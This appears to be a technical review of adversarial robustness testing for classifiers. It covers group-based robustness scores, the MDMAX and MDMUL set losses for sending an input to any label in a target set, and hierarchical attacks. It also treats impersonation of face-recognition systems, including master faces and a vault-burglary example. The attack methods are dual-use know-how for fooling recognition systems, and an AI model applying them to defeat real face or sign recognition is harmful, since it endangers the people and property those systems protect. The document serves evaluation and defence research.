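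The untargeted score is no higher than the group score in any row, and for the two single networks with a defence it is 24 and 31 points lower. On a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network had an untargeted score of 24.1% and a group score of 42.2%, a gap of 18 points. On the full CIFAR-100, the gap was only 3 points (21.4% against 24.6%, with the group score measured on a sample of 1,000 images).

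The gap shrinks as the target set includes more of the wrong labels. The target set contains an average of 53% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10, 83% on the subset and 96% on CIFAR-100, where nearly every wrong label belongs to another family and so suits an attacker who wants any other family. The braking attacker's target set contains only 7–17% of the wrong labels for a given speed limit, so his floor could be looser than any of these, though it may not be, because a 50 km/h sign looks much like an 80 km/h sign. The families in these experiments also group classes that look alike, and an attacker's groups may not. For example, instructors look no more like one another than like students, so there is little reason to expect untargeted attacks on a student's face to make the classifier choose another student rather than an instructor.

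### When the published figure is not a floor

The derivation assumed an ideal attacker, but no real attack is ideal. Ma and colleagues' paper gives a clear example of the consequence. They compared two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary adversarial training and the other with an additional penalty for errors between families. The networks scored almost the same under the untargeted attack, at 39.7% and 38.3%, but under the group attack the first resisted on 77.4% of images and the second on 22.3%.

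The pair resembles the two models with the speed-limit signs, but an ideal attacker could not produce both of the second network's figures. Any image that the group attack moves to another family also has a wrong label, so true untargeted robustness is at most 22.3%, and the measured 38.3% is at least 16 points too high. The untargeted attack missed many alterations that the group attack found, probably because the penalty made the gradient less useful to an untargeted search while targeted searches still worked.

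Ma and colleagues present the case as a warning about their penalty. Anyone who has both scores for the same images can also use it as an easy check on the untargeted attack. A group score below the untargeted score is a sign that the untargeted attack was too weak. The remedy is to count the classifier as fooled on an input if either attack succeeds.

The other assumption, that both scores come from the same source inputs, fails more often. A headline score averages over all classes, and robustness varies widely between classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) measured untargeted robustness for each class on six datasets. The gap between the most and least robust classes was 6 points on MNIST, where overall robustness exceeded 95%. The largest gaps reached 40–50 points on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, and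 80 points on ImageNet.

One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had an overall robustness of 52.1% under PGD, with 71.6% for cars and 25.3% for cats. Robustness averaged 66% across the four vehicle classes and 43% across the six animal classes. These averages are lower bounds on robustness to vehicles being misclassified as animals and to the reverse, respectively, so the overall score understates the first bound and overstates the second.

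This unevenness seems to come largely from the data. Tian and colleagues tested four defences against five attacks, and in all 20 combinations cats were the weakest class and cars the strongest. A stronger attack also lowers the weak classes most. When they modified PGD to exploit the unevenness, one defence lost 10 points overall, but 25 on deer and under 4 on horses. A group score for weak source classes is therefore the most likely to fall under a stronger attack.

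Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* that untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also produced some wrong labels far more often than others. Classes that were easy to attack tended to receive more of the altered images from other classes. If this carries over to targeted attacks, a target set of weak classes is easier to reach than an equally large set of strong classes.

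### Random targets average over very different labels

Targeted attacks give more direct evidence on the last point. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, attacked three undefended ImageNet classifiers with five methods, aiming either at the class closest in meaning to the true one or at the most distant. The average success rate was 46–56% for the closest class and 39–44% for the most distant, depending on which language model or dictionary was used to measure the distance. The share of images whose label changed was close to 80% in both cases, so a test that records only whether the label changed would barely show the difference. These averages mix weak attacks with strong ones, and the contrast is small compared with the one Bai and colleagues saw in adversarially trained networks.

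Attack success rates can differ far more between individual target classes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an attack that develops its image alterations on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then uses them on other classifiers. On CIFAR-100, it made seven classifiers output "bicycle" 93.6% of the time on average, but "road" only 40.5%. The paper attributes such low rates to networks recognising some classes by colour or other coarse features, which small alterations imitate badly.

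The average for "road" also hides a difference between types of network. Attacks succeeded 15–27% of the time on the five convolutional networks and 87–93% of the time on the two transformers. For "bicycle", the success rate was at least 85% on all seven. A buyer would therefore have a strong reason to prefer a convolutional network if the concern was images being misclassified as roads, but almost no reason if it was images being misclassified as bicycles.

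Image size also matters. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that the alteration needed for a given success rate shrinks as the number of input values grows. This held for both targeted and untargeted attacks, though targeted attacks showed a shift that depended on the target class.

A random-target score averages over all such differences. It is neither a lower nor an upper bound on robustness for the group, because the upper bound uses the *lowest* targeted robustness over T, and a randomly drawn target may be a different label in T or fall outside T.

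### The correlation study

The bounds allow ordinary scores to be misleading about a group, and Lin and colleagues set out to show on four datasets that this happens in practice. For road signs, they adversarially trained 100 copies of a network for each combination of several architectures and the two perturbation budgets. The copies saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed, the number that determines a network's random initial parameters. The team measured each copy's accuracy, untargeted robustness, random-target robustness and group-based robustness to the braking attacker. To measure group-based robustness, they tried every useful target for each sign.

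Within each combination, they computed the Pearson correlation between group-based robustness and each other score. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The values lay between −0.4 and 0.4 in every combination according to the paper's text, but only in most combinations according to a caption. At a correlation of 0.4, one score accounts for 16% of the variation in the other. In most combinations, group-based robustness also varied more from copy to copy than the other scores did.

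Lin and colleagues conclude that group-based robustness is at most weakly correlated with every existing metric. This conclusion is sound and useful for copies of one model. A team that trains 100 copies and ships the one with the best untargeted score learns little about how well the braking attacker would do.

It does not follow that untargeted robustness fails to rank models that differ in more than their seed. Copies with different seeds have similar untargeted scores, and a narrow range weakens a correlation even when the underlying relation is strong. Let ρ be the correlation across a wide variety of models, and suppose that keeping to one recipe cuts the spread of untargeted scores to a fraction u of its former size. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation among the copies is

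r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

With ρ = 0.9 and u = 0.2, this gives r = 0.38. A score that predicts group-level risk almost perfectly across the field would therefore show only a weak correlation among the copies, like those in the study. The figures are weakened further because the two scores use different inputs. Lin and colleagues' untargeted score covers all 43 kinds of sign, while their group score covers only the signs that set or end a speed limit.

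Ma and colleagues' six CIFAR-10 models show the same effect on a tiny scale. Across all six, the correlation between untargeted robustness and robustness to the group attack is 0.99, but most of that comes from the two undefended networks, which score zero. Among the four defended models, whose untargeted scores span only 5 points, the correlation is −0.23. Six models are too few to prove much, but the results fit what one would expect if an untargeted score separates defended models from undefended ones but is little help in choosing which of several good defences suits a particular group.

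They also contain the reversal that the bounds permit. The split network with adversarial training scores 4 points lower than its single counterpart on the untargeted test but 7.5 points higher on the group test. Both tests rank the three single networks in the same order, so the reversal appears here only when the design separates the families. A proper test would pool many architectures and defences and compare the scores on the same source inputs. Lin and colleagues' road-sign models could supply part of the data, since their correlations were computed only within each architecture and budget.

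For faces and ImageNet, the team kept the model fixed and changed the groups. The face dataset, PubFig, averages 128 photographs for each of 60 public figures. ImageNet stood in for a face-recognition system with many more people, because the team could neither find nor train a good defended one. They drew their ImageNet groups from 60 of its 1,000 classes. For each dataset, they used 15 combinations of group sizes from 10 to 50 classes, with five random pairs of S and T per combination, for a total of 75 goals per model. Group-based robustness varied widely across these goals, while each ordinary metric gave a single number that sometimes fell outside the range of group-based scores.

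Part of this was inevitable, because adding a label to T can only help an ideal attacker. Goals with 50 targets will therefore tend to show lower robustness than goals with 10. The untargeted score is a floor, so its falling below the whole range is also expected and doesn't mean that the score has failed. It is more telling that robustness changed significantly with the choice of classes even when the sizes of S and T stayed the same, which Lin and colleagues mention in passing. This fits the class-by-class differences that Tian and colleagues found, and it means that the number of useful targets is not enough to estimate the risk.

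Group scores on SST-5 also varied widely across the two goals described earlier and their mirror images. The classifier had no defence and labelled only 55.8% of unaltered sentences correctly, so its untargeted robustness could not exceed 55.8%. A good part of any group score therefore reflects mistakes the classifier makes without an attacker.

### Scores by family since 2025

Recent work has begun to report robustness between families for vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by finding the text label that matches it best. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three published methods for hardening CLIP against altered images, all of which had trained on attacks against specific classes such as "horse" or "taxi". When attacks were aimed at the parent class one level up, such as "equine" or "car", robust accuracy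 on the parent classes was poor. Many of the altered images also fooled the models about the specific class, and more did so as the attack budget grew.

This result is consistent with the floor, which applies to a classifier with one list of labels. There, "equine" is only a name for the set {horse, zebra}, so an attack that moves a horse image out of the equine group must also move it out of the "horse" class. A vision-language model can instead match an image against the word "equine", and an image it matches with "horse" among the specific labels may not match "equine" among the parent labels. For such a model, a robust score on specific classes sets no floor for a test with parent labels, so an operator whose system uses broad categories has to attack it with those categories as the labels.

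*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds the relation between classes into the perturbation budget instead of the attacker's goal. It weights the threat of a change by the distance between classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree. Changes towards a distant class count as less threatening, so the test permits more of them, and a model that mistakes a foxhound for a fire engine scores worse than one that mistakes it for a wolfhound. The weighting reflects distance in meaning, which may have little to do with harm. Speed limits of 120 and 50 are close in meaning, but an attacker who wants a car to brake would benefit if the classifier read 120 as 50.

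## Finding one altered input that lands anywhere in the target set

To measure robustness to an any-target goal, a tester lists the wrong labels that serve an attacker, called the target set T, and then searches for an alteration that gives a label in T the highest logit. Lin and colleagues began with two simple searches built from targeted attacks.

The *exhaustive targeted attack* runs a separate targeted attack for each label in T and succeeds if any of them does. A 120 km/h sign requires seven searches. Lin and colleagues used 100 rounds per search for road signs, so the attack takes 700 gradient calculations per photograph instead of 100. The *random-target attack* draws one label from T, rather than from all the wrong labels, and runs a single search for it. Lin and colleagues call these methods "best guess" and "average guess", respectively.

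The random-target attack succeeds less often than the exhaustive attack when vulnerable inputs can reach only some of the labels in T. In the earlier example, 30 vulnerable photographs can each reach only one of the three halt signs, so the exhaustive attack succeeds on all 30 and the random-target attack succeeds on 10, on average. If each photograph could reach all three signs, both attacks would succeed on all 30. In general, the exhaustive success rate divided by the random-target rate equals the size of T divided by the average number of labels in T that a vulnerable input can reach.

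### Three loss functions

Lin and colleagues wanted to match the success rate of the exhaustive attack using only the compute of a single search. PGD-style attacks can optimize whatever loss the tester chooses, so the researchers kept the search procedure and changed the loss.

They built on the *Minimal Difference* (MD) loss, which Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2021) had proposed for ordinary targeted attacks in *Constrained Gradient Descent*. For a target t it is

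MD(t) = Σ over i ≠ t of ReLU(Z_i + δ − Z_t)

where Z_i is the logit of class i, ReLU(a) means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, and δ is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁵. The loss adds up the amounts by which other classes still beat the target. It reaches zero when the target has the highest logit, and the attack tries to make it as small as possible. Carlini and Wagner's gap between the target and its highest rival, as *JMA* (2024) points out, takes account of only two logits at a time and neglects what the alteration does to the rest. *Constrained Gradient Descent* reports that Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that needs no tuning for each model, finds more successful alterations with the MD loss.

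For a set of targets, the only classes in the way are those outside T. Define the *shortfall* of a target t as

D_t = Σ over i ∉ T of ReLU(Z_i + δ − Z_t)

The two set losses combine the shortfalls differently:

MDMAX = the smallest D_t in T

MDMUL = Σ over t ∈ T of ln D_t

Lin and colleagues write MDMAX with the highest logit in T instead of Z_t. This gives the same number because the target with the highest logit has the smallest shortfall. MDMAX reaches zero exactly when some class in T has a higher logit than every class outside T, which means the attack has succeeded. One of the logarithms in MDMUL then becomes ln 0, which the software evaluates as −∞, so MDMUL also drops to −∞.

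MDMUL is the logarithm of the product of all the shortfalls. The product alone would also reach zero on success, but it can grow too large for the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, which stops near 3 × 10³⁸. Fifty shortfalls of 10, for example, multiply to 10⁵⁰. 32-bit arithmetic also rounds away a δ of 10⁻¹⁵ next to a logit of 5, so a tie can look like a success, and checking the label itself is safest.

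### A worked example

Suppose a classifier knows only five labels and gives a photograph of a 120 km/h sign the following logits.

| Label | Logit | In T? | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.0 | no | |
| 100 | 4.2 | no | |
| 60 | 3.1 | yes | 1.9 + 1.1 = 3.0 |
| stop | 2.9 | yes | 2.1 + 1.3 = 3.4 |
| no entry | 0.5 | yes | 4.5 + 3.7 = 8.2 |

MDMAX is 3.0, the shortfall of "60". MDMUL is ln 3.0 + ln 3.4 + ln 8.2, or about 4.43. The MD loss aimed at "stop" is 3.6, its shortfall of 3.4 plus the 0.2 by which "60" beats it. The attacker has no reason to count that 0.2, because he would also accept the sign being read as "60".

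The mistake grows as the search makes progress. Suppose some alteration lowers "120" to 4.9 and raises "60" to 5.1 and "stop" to 3.5, with "100" still at 4.2. The classifier now outputs "60", so the attack has succeeded and MDMAX is zero. But the MD loss aimed at "stop" has risen to 1.4 + 0.7 + 1.6 = 3.7, so a search that follows it would rate the successful image slightly worse than the original. In the exhaustive attack as Lin and colleagues define it, the search aimed at "stop" would record a failure here. A tester can catch such accidental successes with almost no extra computation by checking whether the classifier's output for each image along the way is anywhere in T.

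MDMAX and MDMUL also pull on the image differently. MDMAX follows the leading target alone: at the starting logits it raises "60", lowers "120" and "100", and ignores "stop" and "no entry". The gradient of MDMUL blends all the targets:

∇MDMUL = Σ over t ∈ T of (1/D_t) ∇D_t

Each target's gradient therefore gets a weight of 1 divided by its shortfall, so the nearest target always gets the largest weight. Here the weights are 1/3.0, 1/3.4 and 1/8.2, or 44%, 39% and 16% of the total, and the search starts by moving toward "60" and "stop" almost equally. Suppose it reaches an image where "120" is at 4.2, "100" at 3.9, "60" at 4.1, "stop" at 3.3 and "no entry" at 0.9. The shortfalls are then 0.1, 1.5 and 6.3, and "60" receives 92% of the weight. MDMUL thus spreads the weight over several targets early in the search and puts most of it on one target near the end.

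Both losses cover targeted and untargeted attacks as special cases. If T holds a single label, MDMAX is the MD loss and MDMUL is its logarithm, whose gradient points in the same direction. If T holds every wrong label, MDMAX becomes the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. Testers already use this gap, called the *margin loss*, in untargeted attacks, and MDMAX shares its known weakness.

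### When the nearest target is a dead end

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues described the weakness in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), four years before the set losses appeared. Maximizing the margin loss raises whichever wrong label currently has the highest logit, even if no permitted alteration can make the classifier predict that label. Their untargeted attack, MultiTargeted, addresses this by running one search per wrong class, each raising that class's logit relative to the correct one's.

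The same thing happens with MDMAX in the road sign example. Suppose one setting p, between −1 and 1, controls the whole alteration. Leaving out "100" and "no entry", suppose also that the logit of "120" stays at 5.0, while "60" has 3.1 + 1.5p and "stop" has 2.9 − 2.5p. The logit of "60" never exceeds 4.6, so no value of p produces "60", but "stop" reaches 5.4 at p = −1 and wins. At the unaltered image, where p = 0, "60" has a higher logit than "stop", so MDMAX raises p to 1 and fails. If the search starts at random, MDMAX succeeds only when p begins below −0.05, which is 48% of the range. MDMUL succeeds from any start below about 0.21, or 61% of the range, because it gives "stop" some weight even when "60" has the higher logit. A search aimed at "stop" succeeds from any start.

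Gowal and colleagues prove this for untargeted attacks. If the logits change linearly with the input within the budget and the set of permitted images is convex, running one search for each wrong class will find a misclassification wherever one exists. Their reasoning extends to any-target goals. In a linear model, every local minimum of the MD loss for one target is also a global minimum, so a descent search reaches the lowest value. If an altered input can land in some class in T, the search for that class will find one. MDMAX takes the smallest of several such functions, so a descent search can stop at a local minimum that is not global. MDMUL does not guarantee success either.

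In a test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, the margin loss with two random starts found a misclassification on 96.2% of the inputs that had one. The rate fell to 92.4% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, and the margin loss missed more often as the number of classes grew. A good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach, so the margin loss does worst on the models whose robustness most needs checking.

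Real networks are not linear, although adversarial training often makes them nearly so around each image. On such networks, MultiTargeted was a slightly stronger attack than PGD. With equal computation, it lowered the accuracy of a well-known defended CIFAR-10 model to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% under a carefully tuned PGD, and that of a TRADES model to 53.07%, compared with 53.70%. On a defended MNIST model that behaves far less linearly, ordinary PGD with many random starts was slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% under MultiTargeted. On ImageNet, a network with special "denoising" layers looked more robust than its standard counterpart under ordinary PGD, but the two looked equally robust under MultiTargeted.

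Gowal and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation because it attacks only the few wrong classes with the highest logits. Two targets per image were enough to beat tuned PGD on all three ImageNet models and three of the four CIFAR-10 models. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) helps to explain why. It examined 115,695 altered images that were made on one network and fooled another, and about 60% of them were given a label that the fooled network had ranked among its top three for the original image. The same shortcut would suit a target set, with the attacker ranking the members of T by logit and running the exhaustive attack on only the first two or three. Lin and colleagues compared their set losses only with attacks on one random target and on all the targets, so their results don't show how much of the set losses' advantage this shortcut would match.

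### Success rates

They tested MDMAX and MDMUL on the same models and goals they had used to study the metric. The ranges below cover both losses and all combinations of model, budget and target set.

| Data | Labels in T | Successes, relative to the exhaustive attack | Successes, relative to the random-target attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 3–7 | 0.62–1.04 | 1.04–2.56 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 10–50 | 0.30–1.21 | 1.19–6.22 |
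| ImageNet | 10–50 | 0.62–1.15 | 7.37–41.53 |

The random-target attack did worse than the alternatives in every comparison. The paper's introduction gives the largest gain as 15 times, but the results section gives 41.53 times. On the face data and ImageNet, a larger T raised the success rates of the set-loss attacks and the exhaustive attack, as expected, while the random-target attack's rate stayed about the same.

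Since the set losses never exceeded 1.15 times the exhaustive rate, the figure of 41.53 also implies that the exhaustive attack on the ImageNet models must have succeeded at least 36 times as often as the random-target attack in that case. That is possible only with 40 or 50 targets, and it means a vulnerable image could reach at most 1.4 of them on average. An attacker who picks one label out of 50 will nearly always pick one that the image can't reach.

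The fast attack compares less favorably with the exhaustive attack than the paper's summary, "comparable or slightly lower", suggests. At a ratio of 0.62, the fast attack missed at least 38% of the possible successes, and in the worst case on faces it missed at least 70%. The top of each range is above 1, so the exhaustive attack's separate searches evidently miss some successes too, perhaps because each one treats the other useful labels as obstacles. The paper is inconsistent about faces, since a caption puts the new losses below the exhaustive attack for every goal, while the text gives an upper ratio of 1.21.

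In the text experiments on SST-5 sentences, however, MDMAX beat even the exhaustive attack. T-PGD, the attack used there, optimizes a weighted sum of two terms, one for changing the label and one for keeping the sentence close to its original meaning. Lin and colleagues replaced only the first term. They explain that with MDMAX the label changes sooner, which leaves more rounds for repairing the meaning, so more of the altered sentences stay close enough to count.

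### Running times

The team timed all four attacks in seconds per batch of images, using one RTX 3090 graphics card and the largest target set for each dataset.

| Data | Images per batch | Labels in T | Exhaustive | Random target | MDMAX | MDMUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 512 | 7 | 11–20 | 1.6–2.8 | 1.5–2.5 | 1.6–2.6 |
| Faces | 64 | 50 | 846 | 16.9 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 10 | 50 | 279 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
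| ImageNet, L-infinity | 10 | 50 | 281 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

The set losses are faster than the exhaustive attack by a factor of almost exactly |T|, because they replace |T| searches with one and a round takes about the same time with any of the losses. At these speeds, testing 10,000 ImageNet images against one goal with 50 targets would take about 78 hours with the exhaustive attack and 1.4 hours with MDMAX.

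The exhaustive attack can also stop on an image as soon as one target succeeds. Lin and colleagues timed this variant on single images. For ImageNet under the L2 budget, it cut the time from 205 to 177 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for either set loss. It cut the time more on faces, from 136 to 58 seconds, where MDMAX took 2.6 and MDMUL 7.8. Stopping early helps little on a robust model, because an image that resists every target still needs every search. In a batch of ten, the full exhaustive attack took 28 seconds per ImageNet image, about a sixth of the time the early-stopping version took on a single image. A tester can combine both methods by running whole batches and removing the solved images before starting on the next target.

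The advantage of the set losses shrinks when a tester has many goals. A targeted search doesn't depend on T, so a tester can reuse its result for every goal whose T includes the targeted label. With goals drawn from 60 classes, as in the face and ImageNet experiments, 59 targeted searches per image cover every possible goal, while MDMAX needs a new search whenever T changes. Lin and colleagues used 75 goals per model, and an average image belongs to the source set in about 29 of them. Over the whole study, MDMAX would therefore need about half as many searches as the exhaustive attack, compared with one fiftieth as many for a single goal with 50 targets.

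The original experiments took several months of computing. The code is public, in the *Official Code Repository for the NDSS'24 Paper* (2023), and includes a short version of the experiments that runs on a laptop in under two hours. This version attacks one small road-sign network for a single round, which is enough to confirm that MDMAX and MDMUL beat choosing a target at random on that network, but not to check the ratios in the first table. The team did not apply for the conference's "Reproduced" badge.

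### What a missed success does to the score

A fast search that misses some successes may still suit an attacker, but a tester who uses it counts every miss as robustness. Suppose the exhaustive attack succeeds on 60% of the photographs and a fast attack finds 30% as many successes, the worst ratio seen on faces. The fast attack then succeeds on 18%, and the tester reports a group-based robustness of 82% for a model whose robustness is at most 40%. Gowal and colleagues warn that weak attacks give "a false sense of security" in this way.

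No fixed adjustment can correct the figure. A reader who sees "82%" and knows only that the ratio ranged from 0.30 to 1.21 can conclude that the exhaustive attack would succeed on between 15% and 60% of the inputs. Comparisons between models are also unreliable if the search misses more on one than on another, as it did with the two ImageNet networks. Lin and colleagues evidently saw the problem, since they used the exhaustive attack whenever they reported group-based robustness, including in their tests of defences.

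A set loss is still useful for finding the easy successes first. If MDMAX succeeds on an image, that image needs no further testing, and the exhaustive attack can then run on the rest. With 50 targets and a 60% success rate in the first stage, this takes an average of 21 searches per image instead of 50. At 20%, a more likely rate for the defended ImageNet models, it takes 41, so this method avoids fewer searches when the model is more robust.

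Trying several losses also helps. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared single losses with mixtures in untargeted attacks and found that no single loss was reliable enough. Switching from cross-entropy to another loss partway through a run lowered measured accuracy by a further 1.1 to 1.4 points on average. In the example with "60" and "stop", MDMAX and MDMUL fail from different starting points, which suggests that a tester would benefit from running both and counting an image as successfully attacked if either works.

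### Attacks on a tree of classes

Several earlier attacks targeted sets of labels defined by meaning. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups and kept its attack from choosing a label in the image's own group. In *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (2022), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki compared the accuracy, speed and stability of 20 methods, 19 of them new, for forcing an image out of its broad category. Jeanneret and colleagues had published the fullest account of such losses the year before, with three attacks on their species classifier.

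They measure how bad an error is by the height at which two species meet in the tree of life. Two species in the same genus are at distance 1, in the same family 2, in the same order 3, and so on up to 7 for two species from different kingdoms. Their *average mistake* is the mean distance over all the misclassified images. The attacks use this distance to choose their targets:

- The *Lower Hierarchical Attack*, LHA@h, aims at species within distance h of the true one.
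- The *Greater Hierarchical Attack*, GHA@h, aims at species at distance h or more. GHA@1 covers every wrong species and is the same as ordinary untargeted PGD.
- The *Node-based Hierarchical Attack*, NHA@h, tries to move the image out of its whole group at height h, such as its family or its order.

LHA and GHA share one loss, which the attack makes as large as possible:

L = −ln [ exp(Z_y) / ( exp(Z_y) + Σ over t ∈ T of exp(Z_t) ) ]

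This is cross-entropy with all classes deleted except the true class y and the targets, and the deletion creates a flaw that MDMAX avoids. In the road-sign example, the loss starts at 0.25. If the attack lowers "120" from 5.0 to 3.0 and changes nothing else, the loss rises to 1.13, which looks like good progress even though "100" now has the highest logit, at 4.2, and the car barely slows. The loss leaves out "100" because that label is neither the true class nor a target, whereas MDMAX is 1.1, which correctly shows that no target has the highest logit.

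NHA keeps every class. It gives each group g a score M_g, the highest logit among its species, and applies cross-entropy to the groups:

L = −ln [ exp(M_own) / Σ over g of exp(M_g) ]

A group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and Jeanneret and colleagues present the maximum as a quicker approximation. The maximum is the better choice for an attacker who cares about the label, because the classifier outputs a single species, and a group can have the largest total probability without containing the species with the highest logit. MDMAX uses a maximum for the same reason, but only over the target classes. Outside the target set T, it counts every class that still scores higher than the best target, whereas NHA counts only the highest-scoring class in the image's own group. NHA's loss also doesn't show exactly when the attack has succeeded. It always exceeds ln 2 (about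 0.69) once another group wins, but it can pass that value earlier if several other groups together outweigh the true one.

Each attack ran for 50 rounds on iNaturalist-H, a set of photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. These figures are for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The model correctly identified 31.4% of the unaltered validation images, and the team attacked only those. The published average mistake distance therefore mixes the new errors with the 68.6% that were wrong from the start, and it rises only from 3.20 under PGD to 3.36 under NHA@6. Subtracting the old errors gives the mean distance of the new ones, shown in the last column.

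| Attack | Correct species after attack | Newly misclassified | Mean distance of the new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (GHA@1) | 12.3% | 19.1% | 3.2 |
| LHA@1 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.0 |
| GHA@6 | 18.4% | 13.0% | 4.0 |
| NHA@1 | 15.1% | 16.3% | 4.1 |
| NHA@3 | 16.4% | 15.0% | 4.3 |
| NHA@6 | 23.1% | 8.3% | 4.6 |

NHA caused the most severe errors but, at the upper levels, the fewest. Among newly misclassified images alone, Jeanneret and colleagues also found that NHA's errors were 0.86 to 1.67 levels more distant than PGD's. Whether fewer but more severe errors do more total damage depends on how harm grows with distance. If harm is proportional to distance, NHA@1 does slightly more total damage than plain PGD, but NHA@6 does less, since 8.3% of the images at distance 4.6 add up to less than 19.1% at 3.2.

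One small result supports the idea that irrelevant targets can make a search less effective. LHA@5 and LHA@6, which exclude the most distant species as targets, lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD did, even though PGD can target any species. The difference was less than a tenth of a point in the team's main comparison.

None of these figures is a group-based score. An attack that tries to leave the kingdom but only changes the species still lowers the accuracy, so the "newly misclassified" column includes failures. GHA@6 must have many of them. If every new error had landed in the target set, the mean distance would be at least 6, so a mean of 4.0 implies that at least about two in five fell short. By the same reasoning, NHA@6 moved at most about 5% of all the images into another kingdom.

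An attacker who wants the classifier to get the order wrong also has reason to attack photographs that it assigns to the wrong species but the right order. Jeanneret and colleagues included such photographs in another test, which added NHA@3 to AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks. Against the same model, the average mistake rose to 4.32, compared with 3.41 for NHA@3 on only photographs whose species the model had identified correctly.

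## Goals that need several inputs to succeed together

The searches described so far alter one input at a time and need only one success. In Lin and colleagues' story, the burglars at the vault have to pass for K different members of staff, with K = 3. They have to choose carefully which of them will face the camera and whom each will imitate, because a few failures in a row set off an alarm.

### The same average, very different risks

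Suppose the bank has 10 staff members and that, on any given night, the burglars have a 20% chance of being able to imitate each one, independently of the others. The chance that they can imitate at least K of the ten is

P(at least K) = 1 − Σ from j = 0 to K − 1 of C(10, j) · 0.2ʲ · 0.8¹⁰⁻ʲ

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to pick j people from ten. For K = 1 this gives 0.89, for K = 2 it gives 0.62, and for K = 3 it gives 0.32. A door that needs one staff member would open on nearly nine nights in ten, and a vault that needs three on about one night in three. The average success rate is 20% in both cases.

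The risk also grows with the number of staff. With 20 staff members and the same 20% chance for each, the burglars can imitate at least three with probability 0.79. Hiring has more than doubled the bank's risk, even though each staff member is as hard to imitate as before.

These figures assume that the burglars' successes with different staff members are independent, which is unlikely. Good lighting on one night, for example, may help them with every staff member. The table keeps their chance of success with each staff member at 20% and changes only how correlated the successes are.

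| Staff whom the burglars can imitate | At least one | At least three |
|---|---|---|
| Each with a 20% chance, independently | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Each with a 40% chance on half the nights, nobody on the others | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Exactly two, every night | 1.00 | 0 |
| Exactly three on two nights in three, nobody on the others | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All ten on one night in five, nobody on the others | 0.20 | 0.20 |

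Correlation can therefore raise or lower the risk to the vault. The second row has a lower chance of one success than the first but a higher chance of three. The fourth row is the worst case for the bank. The burglars can imitate two people per night on average, so they can imitate three or more on at most two-thirds of nights. With an average success rate of 20%, the risk can be anywhere from zero to 67%.

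Speaker recognition offers early evidence that such successes cluster around particular people. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) called a speaker a "wolf" if a system often accepts her voice as somebody else's, and a "lamb" if it often accepts other people's voices as hers. They ran one system on 399,462 trials in which the voice and the claimed identity belonged to different women. Statistical tests gave strong evidence that speakers differed both in how well they passed for others and in how easily others passed for them. The recordings were telephone speech, not attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that differences between telephones might explain part of the effect. They also think that speakers lie on a continuum rather than in separate types.

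A wolf, meaning a burglar who can imitate many staff members, may open the vault alone if the system lets him come back with a new disguise, but a lamb, meaning a staff member whom every burglar can imitate, counts as only one of the K people needed to open it.

Attackers can also try to create a wolf. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) describes artificial "master faces" that each match many people. In some tests, a single face matched over 20% of the people in LFW, a public collection of face photographs. To match more people, the method adds faces one at a time, choosing each to match people the earlier faces missed. Attackers can also start from a real photograph. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports that nine barely altered copies of one photograph of Albert Einstein together matched more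 people in LFW than an earlier set of nine master faces, which had matched 43.82% of the 5,749 people.

Later studies found that master faces did no better than chance against modern systems. But the newest, *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports success at up to 9.5 times the chance rate within 30 tries, using faces tailored to the recognition service behind the system. The chance rates were 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per try, so the attacker's overall success rate stayed below 3%. One face can match several people because these systems accept any face close enough to an enrolled one. The classifiers that Lin and colleagues tested instead give each photograph a single label, so a burglar needs a different alteration for each person he imitates.

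### One burglar for several people, or one for each

If the vault scans one face at a time, the burglars need only K staff members, each of whom at least one burglar can imitate. If it scans all K faces at once, they need K pairs, each made up of a burglar and a staff member that burglar can imitate, with nobody in more than one pair. Mathematicians call this a *matching* of size K.

The difference appears when three burglars try to open a vault that needs three people. For each pairing of a burglar with a staff member, "yes" means that some permitted alteration makes the classifier identify the burglar as that staff member.

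| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Burglar 2 | yes | no | no |
| Burglar 3 | yes | no | no |

At most two of the three burglars can succeed together, because burglars 2 and 3 can each pass only for Anna. This limit holds even though every burglar can pass for some staff member and every staff member can be imitated by some burglar. If the vault checks one face at a time, burglar 1 can open it without help.

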